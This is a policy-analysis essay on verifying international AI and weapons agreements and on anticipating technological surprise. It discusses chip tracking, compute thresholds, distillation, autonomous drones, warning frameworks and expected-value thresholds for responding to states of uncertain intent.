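Proposals for AI agreements combine several of these methods. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, describe ten ways to detect unauthorised training or data centres, grouped by how much access they need. Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, add design checks, based on an IAEA practice, to confirm that a data centre has no hidden rooms for undeclared chips. They also suggest collecting information from suppliers of cooling and other specialised equipment.

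Koopmanschap and Barten divide the task into three parts: stopping declared facilities from breaking the rules, keeping new chips under supervision, and finding existing chips that nobody has declared. They expect the search for undeclared chips to fail first as the amount of compute needed for a dangerous model falls. New chips are easier to control because few factories can make them. Inspectors could follow each chip from the factory to its data centre, much as they tracked centrifuge rotors in Iran, and investigate any that went missing.

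The parties would also have to choose a limit on training compute. Four proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare would ban training runs above thresholds ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations, a thousandfold difference. A lower limit would ban more models, including less powerful ones, but inspectors would have to monitor more sites and find much smaller clusters.

Detection need not be perfect to deter cheating. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* applies a rule from cryptography:

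chance of detection × cost of being caught > expected gain from cheating

Suppose inspectors use three independent methods, each with a 30% chance of finding a violation. Together they have a 66% chance, because 1 − 0.7³ ≈ 0.66. If a state expected to gain 20 units from a violation but lose 40 if caught, it would have reason to comply, because its expected loss would be about 26. But if it expected to gain 100 from a lasting lead in AI, a loss of 40 would not deter it even if detection were certain.

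Daley also argues that an agreement to declare large training runs would give the United States and China some warning of each other's progress. Such an agreement is most attractive if neither country expects a temporary lead to become permanent, since a country that did would have little reason to give its rival that warning.

Monitoring also creates the danger that Coe and Vaynman found in weapons inspections. Daley warns that records of chip use could reveal how quickly a country can mobilise its compute, where its bottlenecks are and which sites do national security work. Better AI tools would let a rival learn more from the same records, so a country might release fewer of them. The rival, still uncertain, would then demand more access.

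Daley's main remedy is "filterability": a monitoring system should separate the fact inspectors need from everything else. For example, it might confirm that a training run stayed below the limit without disclosing the model's design. The owner could check what the system collected and kept. Nobody has yet shown that this would work across a whole agreement against a hostile state.

The United Nations' *Verification of frontier AI* (2025) extends verification beyond hardware to claims about safety tests, a system's capabilities and how people use it. These claims bear more directly on an actor's purpose than a chip count does, but checking them requires much deeper access. A hedging state could comply fully with limits on training runs and still keep the option to build the capability later, as it could under nuclear safeguards.

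### When less hardware is enough

Training compute is a useful warning sign only while powerful models need a lot of it. At the current rate Parshall uses, algorithms improve about threefold a year, which would cut the operations needed for a given result to one ninth in two years. The training run that took 290 days on 100,000 H100s would then need about 11,000 to finish in the same time. Power use would fall from about 130 MW to 14 MW, which is close to the limit for reliable satellite detection. A year later it would be under 5 MW.

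A fixed threshold therefore becomes less useful over time, and lowering it makes enforcement harder. Models can also improve after training by using more compute on each problem, so Daley recommends treating large training runs as a warning of possible capability rather than a measure of it.

Better algorithms will not remove the need for hardware, because they also help the owners of large clusters. If military advantage depends on having more capable models than a rival, the leaders may still need enormous data centres. Running models at scale also takes compute, and Pruet and colleagues leave open whether the amount available for inference will become decisive for economic growth and military strength. Small clusters are most worrying when a model only has to reach a fixed level of ability to be dangerous.

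Distillation also makes production an unreliable guide to capability. A developer collects answers from a strong model and uses them to train another one, which can acquire some of the first model's abilities at much lower cost. The expensive production then takes place at the company that built the first model, possibly in another country. An analyst who estimated the second developer's progress from its chips alone would underestimate it. The company running the stronger model may have better evidence, because it can see unusual patterns in the questions it receives.

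A state could also steal a finished model. Hickey points out that the numbers that make up a model fit into fairly small files, and according to the report that TIME covered, AI companies' security is too weak to keep out a determined state. The thief would need enough accelerators to run the model but would not have to train it. A low estimate of a country's training capacity therefore does not rule out its having a capable model.

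### Weapons that change with their software

A drone may find a target by itself but wait for a person to approve the attack. If its software already recognises targets and controls the weapon, an update could remove the approval step without any change to the airframe, camera, warhead or factory. An analyst could therefore count the drones exactly and still not know whether they were autonomous weapons, meaning weapons that can select and attack targets without further human approval.

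This is a harder problem than the one at Votkinsk, where the banned missile had a different second stage from the permitted one. Hickey rates military hardware as highly distinguishable but warns that inspectors would struggle to confirm which model a weapon uses, because its owner can easily change the software. Even if inspectors found that a drone required approval, they would learn little about how it would behave after the next update. American policy requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, but a foreign observer cannot tell from the outside of a weapon whether it complies with that rule.

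Production evidence can still rule out some kinds of autonomy. For example, a drone without suitable sensors or enough onboard computing power could not recognise targets by itself. But a drone's components cannot show that its owner has chosen to use the kinds of autonomy they allow.

Staffing and exercises are more informative about that choice. Suppose one operator can supervise ten drones. A unit that regularly launches 1,000 at once would need 100 operators. If it had only 20, the drones would probably be doing more by themselves. They might be navigating without help while people still approved every attack. To tell whether the drones were also choosing targets, an analyst would need test records, operators' instructions or evidence from combat.

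## Guarding against surprise while intent stays unclear

Analysts can map production steps only for capabilities someone has thought to look for, so they have no watch list for a weapon that does not exist yet or a civilian product that an army has just found a use for. Even when analysts notice a development in time, officials may have to respond before its purpose is clear.

Neither problem has a settled method. A 2024 National Intelligence University monograph finds surprisingly little consensus among American intelligence agencies on how to define warning, and no underlying theory of how to practise it.

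### Starting from what an adversary would want to defeat

The obvious way to look for new threats is to list promising technologies. The National Research Council's *Avoiding Surprise in an Era of Global Technology Advances* (2005), written for the Defense Intelligence Agency, compares several such lists and finds them remarkably similar. Nearly all included information technology, biotechnology and nanotechnology, which gives an analyst little idea of what to look for. The committee therefore started from the defender's own strengths and proposed five steps:

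1. Decide which American capabilities would matter most if somebody threatened them.
2. Identify technologies that an adversary could use against those capabilities, and the signs that it was adopting them.
3. Assess each technology's accessibility, maturity and consequence.
4. Decide how much effort each one deserves.
5. Tell intelligence collectors what to look for.

Accessibility has three levels. At the first, anyone can buy the technology off the shelf. The second requires an investment of up to a few hundred thousand dollars, and the third requires millions or billions, which usually limits it to states.

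A technology's maturity has four levels. It is at "futures" when analysts can imagine a threat but have seen no sign of it, and at "watch" while they monitor publications for breakthroughs. It reaches "warning" when there are signs of a prototype, and "alert" when a known adversary has an operational capability. With these levels, analysts don't have to make date predictions, which the committee considered almost always inaccurate.

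The maturity scale is less useful for judging purpose. Its upper levels mostly describe how far the technology has progressed, although the committee meant the scale to capture what analysts know about an adversary's intentions. A hedger that built a prototype and stopped would reach "warning" just as a builder would.

The method has had only a partial trial. The National Research Council committee met three times, for two days each, and its members tended to pick technologies they already knew. They assessed threats to four American capabilities, including air superiority, but excluded weapons of mass destruction at the agency's request and left the last two steps to later studies. Specialists were able to fill in the charts, but the trial did not test whether the charts would have given warning of a real threat.

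### Deciding which warnings deserve action

The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, divides surprises into two groups in *Capability Surprise Volume I* (2009). "Known surprises" are threats for which the evidence is clear but the country has not prepared, such as attacks on computer networks and satellites. "Surprising surprises" are hidden among hundreds or thousands of other possibilities. In both groups, the board found that the main failure was in deciding which possibilities to act on, and it thought a shortage of warnings was rarely the problem.

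The Defense Science Board's *Capability Surprise Volume II* (2010) proposes a new office, with a staff of 100 to 200 professionals, to make those decisions quickly and bring them to the Secretary of Defense. Its analysts would scan every field of research roughly and then watch a few closely. The scan would concentrate on people and institutions, because every field has them. Software would do much of the reading, since scientists were publishing more than 600,000 articles a year by 2003.

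For the few technologies that looked most dangerous, a "red team" playing the adversary would design and build prototypes of new threats, while a "blue team" worked on countermeasures. A working prototype is better evidence than an expert's opinion that a threat is feasible. Building one would also show analysts which parts, machines and tests a foreign programme would need, giving them a production map for a technology that had none.

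The board based these proposals on past surprises and on organisations that seemed to manage surprise well. It did not measure whether the proposed warning office would catch more threats. Participants at a 2009 National Academies symposium shared some of its concerns, judging that the US government lacked the staff, networks and integration to avert technology surprise. In *Final Report of the Defense Science Board Task Force 2008 Summer Study*, Hicks (2010) responded for the Pentagon's policy office. He agreed with much of the board's work and welcomed faster fielding of new equipment, but did not mention the warning office.

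### Following people and money

Promising research may sit unused for years until somebody with money and a plan picks it up. *Strategic Latency and Warning* (Davis, Gac and Nacht, 2016) reports on a workshop where Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory asked six outside experts, several of them from business, how technologies succeed. The experts described a fairly small group of determined entrepreneurs and investors who mostly know one another. Davis and his co-authors concluded that following these people "may well be a more predictive route" than trying to track countless technologies.

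The experts also thought a technology becomes a threat only when it is part of a plan to use it for a specific purpose. Such a plan needs doctrine, command systems and other support, which outsiders may be able to see. This is similar to the argument for watching militarization in a nuclear programme. The experts' point also applies to old technology. China built islands in the South China Sea with ordinary dredging and landfill, which nobody would have listed as emerging technologies.

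The evidence for following people is limited. It comes from one workshop, where small groups assessed China, North Korea and Russia, and no group had expertise on its assigned country. Venture investors are also a poor guide to secret state programmes, which do not need their money. The idea still has some historical support, since an analyst following the German engineers who helped Iraq might have found its enrichment programme sooner. A fair test would compare how well the people and the technologies that analysts could have followed in 2010 each predicted the capabilities that appeared over the next decade.

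### Looking for uses that others have overlooked

American planners may overlook a use that a rival's armed forces see in a technology. Shlapak, Ohlandt and Schmid, in *Measuring China's Science and Technology Progress*, describe a RAND framework for finding such uses early. Analysts begin with China's long-term goals, work out what its armed forces would need to achieve them, and then search for research that would meet those needs.

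In one trial, specialists on China agreed that being able to subdue Taiwan would remain a core military mission until the dispute was resolved. A second group considered what China might need for a campaign 20 years ahead and suggested attacks on the computer hubs behind America's networked and autonomous forces. A third group, made up of technology experts, proposed some expected methods, such as cyber attack. It also proposed disabling electronics with a non-nuclear electromagnetic pulse, which the researchers had not expected.

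The researchers then searched patents and publications in English and Chinese, and narrowed the idea to high-power microwave weapons. They found that Chinese researchers and organisations accounted for 90% of the world's new patents related to this technology, and that much of the work was military in character. They concluded that China might be able to deploy such weapons by 2030. China produces a large share of patents in many fields, so the 90% figure would be more informative if compared with China's share in similar technologies that have no military use.

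The framework tracks progress with 17 measures of research output, capacity and leadership interest. They include patents, test facilities, defence-funded research and mentions in official newspapers. Shlapak and colleagues expect these measures, at best, to rank China's interests from stronger to weaker.

The best evidence for the framework is a retrospective test on hypersonic weapons, which fly at more than five times the speed of sound. Using only public data, the RAND researchers found that China's interest would have been evident by 2007. In 2001, a CIA-sponsored panel had put hypersonic military aircraft in the lowest of its three tiers, according to the National Research Council. But the RAND researchers already knew that hypersonic weapons had become important, and their public summary does not give a false-alarm rate. If 10 of 200 technologies would become important weapons, and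 the framework flagged nine of them along with 20% of the rest, analysts would have 47 warnings, 38 of them false.

Public data also become less useful once a project turns secret, though Shlapak and colleagues point out that a sudden disappearance of publications could itself be a clue. In 1942, for example, the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that Western journals had stopped publishing research on nuclear fission, and he wrote to Stalin urging work on a bomb.

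### Preparing for threats that nobody predicted

Better scanning helps only if its results reach decision-makers. In *Anticipating and Navigating Strategic Technological Surprise*, a paper for Stanford's Hoover Institution, Langan Riekhof and Lin (2026) give the example of R1, a model that the Chinese AI company DeepSeek released in 2025. It shocked American policymakers but not most AI researchers, who could follow China's progress in papers, patents and commercial activity. Langan Riekhof and Lin blame a lack of regular contact between officials and researchers, along with the assumption that better models required better chips.

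Langan Riekhof and Lin look for surprise throughout a technology's life. A discovery may be new, arrive early, find an unexpected use or spread faster than anyone expected. Its effects may also take decades to appear or depend on other technologies. To prepare, they recommend continuous scanning, scenario exercises, rehearsed response plans and a permanent "devil's advocate" who makes policymakers plan for unlikely events. They also recommend reviewing past surprises to learn why officials failed to act on warnings. They call their framework provisional and report no test of it. The DeepSeek case supports their advice about talking to researchers, but one case cannot show that the whole framework would improve warning.

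The National Academies' *Preventing Technology Surprise* (2026) gives more weight to adapting than to predicting. Its committee compares monitoring to a smoke alarm, which gives people time to react but doesn't predict the fire. The report is about the US Army's own research, so it uses historical cases to explain surprise and does not test a warning method.

One of those cases is chaff, the metal strips that aircraft drop to confuse radar. Germany tested something similar in the Second World War but stopped for fear that Britain would learn of it and develop a countermeasure. Britain developed chaff anyway and used it against German radar. The case suggests that a defender should usually keep studying a feasible weapon even if it does not want to be the first to use it.

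The committee also uses an older Defense Intelligence Agency classification that divides surprise into four types. The table shows which warning method may be best suited to catching each type.

| Type of surprise | Example | Best-placed method | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific breakthrough | American stealth aircraft | Broad scanning of papers and patents | The work becomes secret early |
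| Secret progress | Britain's breaking of the German Enigma cipher | Following the few people able to do the work | The state hides them as well |
| Faster progress than expected | The first Soviet atomic bomb, in 1949 | Repeating RAND's measures every year | Public data lag behind the work |
| New use of existing technology | Hobby drones in Ukraine | Red teams that build prototypes | There are too many possible uses to try |

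Using several methods together would catch more threats but also produce more false alarms. Officials would then need a rule for deciding how much evidence justifies a response.

### The threshold for acting

Suppose officials can act now or do nothing, and p is the probability that a state is building the capability. If the state is not building, acting does harm C compared with doing nothing. If it is building, acting brings a net benefit B. On average, acting is better when

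p × B > (1 − p) × C

Adding p × C to both sides gives p × (B + C) > C, so officials should act when

p > C/(C + B)

The threshold depends only on the ratio of C to B. The numbers below are invented.

| Response | C | B | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| A cheap diplomatic enquiry | 0.1 | 2 | about 5% |
| A military strike | 10 | 10 | 50% |

An enquiry has so few downsides that even a small suspicion justifies it. In the invented example used earlier to combine indicators, the probability of building was 18% given a surplus of enriched uranium. That would be high enough to justify an enquiry but far too low to justify a strike.

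In the same example, a single report of weapon-specific parts raised the probability to 54%, which is above the threshold at which a strike is better than doing nothing. But at 54% the enquiry is still better than the strike, with an expected value of about 1.0 compared with 0.54 × 10 − 0.46 × 10 = 0.8. The strike becomes better than the enquiry only above about 55%.

The thresholds also show when disagreement between analysts matters. If their estimates ranged from 30% to 70%, every estimate would support the enquiry, so officials could send it without waiting for the analysts to agree. Only some of the estimates would justify a strike, so officials would have good reason to find out why the analysts disagreed.

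### What the formula leaves out

The formula treats the state's purpose as fixed, but pressure can turn a hedger into a builder. Suppose a strike on a hedger had a 30% chance of doing this, and that the change would add 20 units of harm. C would rise from 10 to 16, and the threshold from 50% to 62%. If the strike would also delay a real builder rather than stop it, reducing B from 10 to 4, the threshold would be 80%. Levite and Dalton find that leaders often put off using force for these reasons.

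It is easy to overestimate how long the benefit of a strike will last. A Defense Science Board panel wrote that Israel's 1981 attack on an Iraqi reactor had set back that technical effort "almost permanently". That may be true of the reactor, but Iraq later pursued several methods of uranium enrichment in secret. An estimate of B should therefore include the other routes the state could take after an attack.

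Waiting may bring better evidence, but options may close in the meantime. Suppose the probability that the state is building is 60%, so an immediate strike has an expected value of 2. In three months inspectors will establish for certain whether the state is building, but by then striking a builder would bring a benefit of only 6. Waiting is worth 0.6 × 6 = 3.6, because officials would strike only if the state was building. If the benefit fell to 3 instead, waiting would be worth only 1.8, and striking now would be slightly better.

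This calculation favours waiting only because the inspectors are certain to provide an answer. Officials who wait in the hope that the uncertainty will clear may lose options and gain nothing. In 2012 the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, publicly treated enrichment to 20% as a red line for Iran. Levite and Dalton note that Iran had gone well past that level, but Israel did not attack until mid-2025. Waiting postponed a war, but during those years inspectors lost track of Iran's centrifuge production.

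The formula also covers only one state at a time. A government might persuade a hedger to stop by offering it a security guarantee or help with nuclear power, and other states might start hedging in the hope of a similar offer. Suppose ending one programme is worth 5 units to the government, but the deal leads two more states to start hedging and each does 3 units of harm. The government would then be 1 unit worse off than without the deal.

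One way to reduce this problem is to reward states that never approach the threshold. Levite and Dalton suggest that suppliers should give more assistance and easier access to nuclear technology to states that do not enrich uranium or reprocess fuel, and should expect more openness from states that do. A state that started a programme to attract a reward would then lose benefits it already had.

### How the responses survive a mistake

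Officials usually have options between doing nothing and going to war. One is counter-hedging, which means preparing a defence or a matching capability without completing it, so that it would be ready sooner if the other state built its own capability. The table compares the main responses.

| Response | If the state is not building | If the state is building | Can officials reverse it? |
|---|---|---|---|
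| Further collection | Little harm, unless spying comes to light | Better evidence, but less time | Yes |
| Demands for reassurance | The state can answer them, though it may resent them | Refusal adds some evidence, but the state may stall | Yes |
| Export controls | Lost trade, and a reason to make the goods at home | Slower work where it depends on imports | Partly |
| Counter-hedging | Wasted money, and possibly a frightened rival | A quicker response | Mostly |
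| Force | Deaths, possible war and a new reason to build | Delay, perhaps without a lasting result | No |

Further collection is the safest response if the actor's intent has been misjudged, and some of it can be done quite openly. The Defense Science Board recommended more contact between American and foreign scientists, including at international competitions. A state that wanted to hide its work would have to close more of these channels, and closing them might attract attention. But American scientists would also reveal something about their own work.

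Demands for reassurance also do limited harm if the suspicion is wrong, provided a peaceful state can meet them. Levite and Dalton propose that any state with large enrichment or reprocessing activities should have to show a commercial need for them. They would also limit stocks of sensitive material and create a standing body under the UN Security Council to investigate weapons work outside the IAEA's mandate. If the same rules applied to every state, a request would seem less like an accusation. But the major powers cooperate less on these matters than they used to, and states without nuclear weapons are unlikely to accept new restrictions while disarmament is stalled.

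Export controls are harder to reverse than they look, because by the time a government lifts a ban, the other state may have built its own factories or found another method. Langan Riekhof and Lin describe how Chinese engineers with limited access to advanced chips wrote software that made better use of the chips they had. Controls may slow a builder, but they can also move its progress to a step that analysts are not watching.

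Levite and Dalton suggest a narrower measure: companies exporting nuclear technology for peaceful purposes would tell the IAEA if a customer handled it in an unusual way. This would preserve a source of evidence that a complete ban would cut off. It would place little burden on honest customers, although it would do less than a ban to slow dishonest ones.

The risk of counter-hedging depends on what a government prepares. Plans to replace encryption that a future quantum computer could break would be useful whoever built the computer first, and they threaten nobody. Preparing a matching weapon is riskier, because the other state is also unsure of intent and may mistake a hedge for a decision to build. If it responds by expanding its own preparations, each government will see the other's actions as confirmation of its fears. Purely defensive measures are therefore the safest counter-hedge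 while intent is unclear, but some capabilities have no good defence.

Force is the worst response if the judgement behind it is mistaken, since nobody can reverse the deaths or restore the other state's trust. It can also destroy the evidence that would reveal the mistake, and inspectors still cannot account for Iran's enriched uranium. Levite and Dalton expect leaders to resist using force to stop a state from reaching the nuclear threshold, even if those leaders would consider using it to stop the state from crossing. That distinction is hard to apply, since outsiders may not see the state start to cross.

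A government can plan part of its response before a crisis by writing down which indicators would justify each action and who would decide. Publishing these thresholds may deter a state from crossing them, but a state that is hedging would then know how far it can go, and a state that is building the capability would know which step to hide or leave until last. Keeping the thresholds private avoids that problem, but they cannot deter anyone who does not know about them.
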